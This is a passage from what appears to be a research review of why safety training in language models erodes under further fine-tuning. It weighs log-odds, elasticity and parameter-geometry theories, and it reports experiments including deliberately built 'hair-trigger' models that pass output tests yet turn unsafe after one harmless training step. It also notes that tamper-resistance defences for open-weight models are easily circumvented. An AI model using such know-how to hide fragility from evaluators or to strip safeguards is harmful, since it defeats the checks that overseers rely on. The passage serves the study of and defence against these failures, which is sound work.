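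Two of their other results are less informative. Starting the answer with an apology reduced unsafe answers from 85.7% to 34.9% in one damaged Llama model. They take this as a sign that the model's knowledge of safety was intact, but a refusal opening also makes pretrained models without safety training much safer, as the earlier measurements on Llama-2-7B showed. Copying the final layer's activity from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. That activity almost completely determines the next word, so copying it would probably have worked wherever in the network the damage lay.

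The log-odds account explains why a small change can undo safety training, but not why harmless data causes that change. If the model is conditioned separately on each prompt, training on cookery or grammar should not affect how it responds to requests for malware. Assuming that the model infers an author from the data doesn't explain much more, because a careful assistant and a reckless one would answer a cookery question the same way. The cause must lie in how the network generalises from one prompt to another.

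If further training undoes the tilt, the model should also move back towards the pretrained model. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured this movement in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* after training on 3,000 Dolly examples. They chose the examples either at random or for their medium-sized gradients, which excludes the examples that would change the model most.

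| Model and choice of examples | KL divergence, pretrained model | KL divergence, safety-trained model | Harmful requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, medium gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medium gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9 |

In both families, the model that lost more safety was closer to the pretrained model and further from the safety-trained one. But the Llama models were still much closer to the safety-trained model, so the return was far from complete. An average divergence also can't show whether the unsafe answers came back in their old proportions. Applying the ratio test described earlier to unsafe answers could check this, since their probabilities should all have risen by the same factor on a given prompt.

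### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call the tendency to return to pretrained behaviour "elasticity" and explain it through data compression. A text to which a model assigns probability p can be encoded in about −log₂ p bits, so a model that predicts a dataset well can also compress it well. They consider a model of limited size that compresses three datasets together: a huge one from pretraining, a small one from safety training and an even smaller new one. Their theorem is that, as the new dataset grows, compression of the safety data changes faster than compression of the pretraining data, by a factor roughly equal to the ratio of the two datasets' sizes. If the pretraining dataset were 100,000 times larger, compression of the safety data would change about 100,000 times as fast. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where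 the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

The size effect depends on the proof's assumption that text frequencies follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few texts are very common and most are rare. If no text could occur in more than one dataset, the codes for pretraining and safety data would lengthen by the same amount under the mixture formula that the proof starts from. The theorem also describes a model trained on all three datasets at once, whereas real fine-tuning comes last and can override much of what the model learned before. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect safety training to be fragile, but is less useful for estimating how fragile it is.

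The experiments test two parts of elasticity. To test "resistance", Ji and colleagues saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on answers from later ones and later versions on answers from earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though the difference was often small. For one pair of Llama2-7B versions on safety data, for example, the loss was 0.273 in this direction and 0.281 in the other. Loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so the gap doesn't only measure how hard the model is to change.

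To test "rebound", Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples were safer at first, but lost safety faster during the unsafe training and ended up less safe. The decline then levelled off, as expected when a model nears its pretrained behaviour. Among Qwen models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the larger ones also lost safety faster at first, as did versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

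A shift in log-odds can't explain why the safer models ended up less safe. Training on unsafe answers lowers ℓ at a rate proportional to μ, because the slope of log(1−μ) with respect to ℓ is −μ. A model that is 99% safe therefore loses log-odds slightly faster than one that is 90% safe. But if ℓ alone determined what happened next, the first model would follow the second's path with a delay once it had fallen to 90%, so it could never become the less safe of the two.

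Guo and colleagues' results show a similar reversal with harmless data. The copies trained on 256 extra safety examples started safer than the original models but ended less safe in all four comparisons. But the copies trained on 10,000 extra examples always did better than those trained on 256, so more safety training doesn't always make a model more fragile. Something besides the log-odds must differ between these models.

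### Why a stock refusal is easily lost

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a candidate for the missing quantity. In the simplest version of their theory, an answer is a single token and training adjusts each token's score separately. For a small learning rate η, their formula implies that

change in ℓ = η × [D − μ·C_S + (1−μ)·C_U].

C_S and C_U are the collision probabilities among the model's safe and unsafe answers, respectively, and each is higher when those answers are less varied. D is the chance that a random answer in the new training data matches a random safe answer from the model, minus the chance that it matches a random unsafe one, so it is positive when the new data look more like the model's safe answers. Huang and colleagues call D the "driving force" and the rest of the bracket the "rebound force".

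Suppose a model is 99% safe, the new data resemble neither kind of answer, so that D = 0, and C_U is 0.1. The log-odds of a safe answer fall by 0.79η per step if the model nearly always gives the same refusal (C_S = 0.8), but by only 0.20η if its safe answers are more varied (C_S = 0.2). This is because training raises the scores of the answers in the data and lowers those of other answers in proportion to their current probability, so the score of a single dominant refusal falls the most.

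Pure tilting leaves C_S and C_U at their base-model values, however large λ is, so this formula does not explain why a tilted model with deeper safety training would end up less safe. It does explain this if training has also concentrated the safe answers on a few stock refusals. If this explanation is right, the reversals that Ji and colleagues observed reflect mode collapse among safe answers, and so count against claim 2. The same explanation could account for why 10,000 extra examples might do less damage than 256, if the larger set taught more varied refusals, but Guo and colleagues did not test this.

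Huang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on four safety datasets, ranging from one fixed refusal to refusals in many styles. The models lost safety faster after training on the narrower sets, even when compared at the same safety rate, and whether the later training was harmful or harmless. In other experiments, safety quickly returned to its level before safety training, however long that training had lasted, which agrees only partly with Ji and colleagues. Models trained into emergent misalignment also recovered within a few steps of training on harmless data.

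A third round of training showed that earlier training still affected the models after its visible effects had gone. Huang and colleagues made models safe, reversed the training until their safety rates matched the original model's, and then repeated the safety training. Models that had received more safety training the first time became safe again faster. Since their starting safety rates were about equal, those rates again did not predict how the models would respond to further training. The models' full output distributions may still have differed, as the theory predicts. Huang and colleagues did not measure the two forces directly, and they assume that the way training on one text affects another stays fairly stable, which may not be true of long training runs.

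### The geometry of safety loss

The single-token formula leaves out how training on one prompt changes the scores on another. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, approach this question through the network's parameters. They assume that safety is sensitive to changes in only a few directions of parameter space. Near the safety-trained model, the loss of safety is about

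½ Δᵀ F Δ,

where Δ is the change in the parameters and F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly each direction affects the probabilities of safe answers. If 1,000 of a model's three billion directions mattered, a random change would have only about one three-millionth of its squared length in them. Harmless training should then be almost perfectly safe.

Real training doesn't move in random directions. Let g be the gradient of the new task's loss and H the matrix of its second derivatives. After a short training time t, the parameters have moved by about

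−t·g + ½t²·Hg.

Even if g has no component in the sensitive directions, Hg may have one. Movement in those directions then grows as t², where t is training time, and the loss of safety grows as t⁴ because it depends on the square of that movement. Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the loss of safety by 16. This fits the log-odds account, because a small shift δ in log-odds produces a KL divergence of about ½μ(1−μ)δ². If δ grows as t², the divergence grows as t⁴.

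Springer and colleagues call the resulting loss of safety inevitable, but their theorem assumes that Hg has a component in the sensitive directions, which is the main thing one would want to establish. They didn't measure this component, because this would take too much computation for models of this size, and their experiments don't test the fourth-power law. They did confirm that a few directions dominate F.

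They also trained two small models on several datasets and had another model rate the harmfulness of their answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5. With full training, which can change all the weights, 100 mathematics problems raised the score of Qwen3-1.7B from 1.24 to 3.42, but that of Llama-3.2-3B only from 1.11 to 1.38. With LoRA, the same problems left the Llama model's score at 1.10. So a harmless task does not always damage safety. The overlap between the weight changes and the sensitive directions mostly separated the dangerous datasets from the safe ones in full training, but not with LoRA. Calculating this overlap requires the finished model's weights, so it is better suited to explaining damage after training than to predicting it.

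Guo and colleagues also measured curvature, and found that safety training made it about a hundred times smaller in most layers. After harmless training, the curvature rose by a factor of 11.2 in part of the last layer, compared with 1.2 for a science test. They think this rise helps cause safety to collapse, but it could also be a result of the collapse. The slope of a refusal's log probability with respect to the log-odds ℓ is 1−μ, which is close to zero when refusal is nearly certain and grows as refusals become less likely. A fall in log-odds would therefore increase the measured curvature, whatever caused the fall.

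### Same answers, different response to training

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that a model's output distribution does not, in general, determine how the model responds to further training, because different parameters can produce exactly the same outputs. Differences in output distributions could still account for the different responses described so far.

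In a toy model, the log-odds of safety are the product of two parameters, ℓ = uv. One version has u = v = 2 and another has u = 0.1 and v = 40, so ℓ is 4 in both and testing their answers cannot distinguish them. In a small gradient step, each parameter changes in proportion to the other, so ℓ changes in proportion to u² + v². This sum is 8 for the first version and about 1,600 for the second, so the same training example changes the second version's log-odds about 200 times as much.

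Bakman and colleagues extend this idea to neural networks. Multiplying one layer by an invertible matrix and the next by its inverse leaves every output unchanged but alters the gradients. They prove that, under mild conditions, some choice of matrix makes the network give a forbidden answer after a single gradient step, even if the training data are harmless. No test of outputs alone can rule this out, however many questions it includes. The number of forbidden answers that one step can produce grows in proportion to the width of the hidden layer.

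They then deliberately trained language models to behave this way. The table shows the share of safe answers to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, before and after one gradient step on 32 harmless Alpaca examples.

| Model | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, original | 0.975 | 0.973 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fragile version | 0.954 | 0.085 |
| Mistral 7B, original | 0.852 | 0.809 |
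| Mistral 7B, fragile version | 0.948 | 0.044 |

The fragile models also failed after a training step on Alpaca examples that had not been used to build them, but a step on mathematics problems had little effect. Bakman and colleagues write in a short summary of the work that the failure persists over hundreds of training steps.

These tests sample only part of the output distribution, so the fragile and original models may differ on untested prompts or in the probabilities of answers too rare to appear in a test. They differ somewhat even on the tests, since the fragile Llama model scored 0.929 on another safety benchmark and the original 0.970. Bakman and colleagues accept that wider testing might reveal that their language models are fragile, but they answer that someone could add any fixed set of test questions to the training that keeps a fragile model's answers safe.

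The reply holds against the experiments, which don't show that two language models with identical distributions respond differently, but not against the theorem, where the outputs are exactly the same for every input. Output distributions alone therefore can't predict how a model will respond to new training. To predict recovery, the log-odds account must also assume that the parameters let later training easily lower the log-odds while leaving the proportions within each group largely unchanged. For the same reason, quick recovery can't prove that a model was tilted, since a network very close to the conditioned model could lose its safety in one step and a tilted one could stay safe through a long training run.

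How much this matters for ordinary models is unclear. Bakman and colleagues do not claim that such extreme fragility arises without deliberate training, and the original models barely changed after the same step. Ordinary safety training may produce parameters that respond fairly regularly to further training, in which case the output distribution would still be a useful guide.

### Safeguards meant to last

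Some defences protect against accidental loss of safety by limiting what fine-tuning can change. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, the original Llama model gave unsafe answers to only 2.4% of harmful requests after LoRA training on 100 harmless examples, compared with 75.4% after full fine-tuning. After 5,000 examples with LoRA, Llama's rate was 44.8%, while the Qwen model's rate had risen only from 7.3% to 9.1%. A method that steers training towards flatter regions of parameter space helped less, with a rate of 63.3% for Llama after 100 examples. Springer and colleagues argue that blocking a fixed set of sensitive directions, as in the null-space approach of Niu and colleagues, protects a model only temporarily, because the sensitive directions change during training.

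Choosing the training examples can also limit the return of harmful behaviour. Bach and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks in sequence. With their selection method, the model complied with 6.0% of harmful requests at the end, compared with 16.6% after ordinary training and 11.8% when they selected the same share of examples at random. Selecting the examples with the smallest gradients reduced compliance to 3.0%, but lowered the average task score by 1.8 points. The method requires no safety data, but whoever runs the training must agree to use it.

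Models with public weights need protection against people who want to remove the safeguards, and defences against this have a worse record. Several groups have trained models to resist harmful fine-tuning, but Bakman and colleagues report that a later evaluation found these defences not truly robust against attackers who adapted to them. More recently, *A Few Steps Further* (2026) found that such defences erode under continued training, and *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reached a similarly negative conclusion. Defences have been difficult to compare because researchers used different attacks, assumptions and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of tests and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, including some with added defences.

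The log-odds account may explain why lasting protection is hard to add after pretraining. If a safeguard changes only how likely unsafe answers are, later training only has to reverse that change. Filtering the pretraining data changes the base model itself, which may be why its protection lasted much longer in experiments by O'Brien and colleagues.
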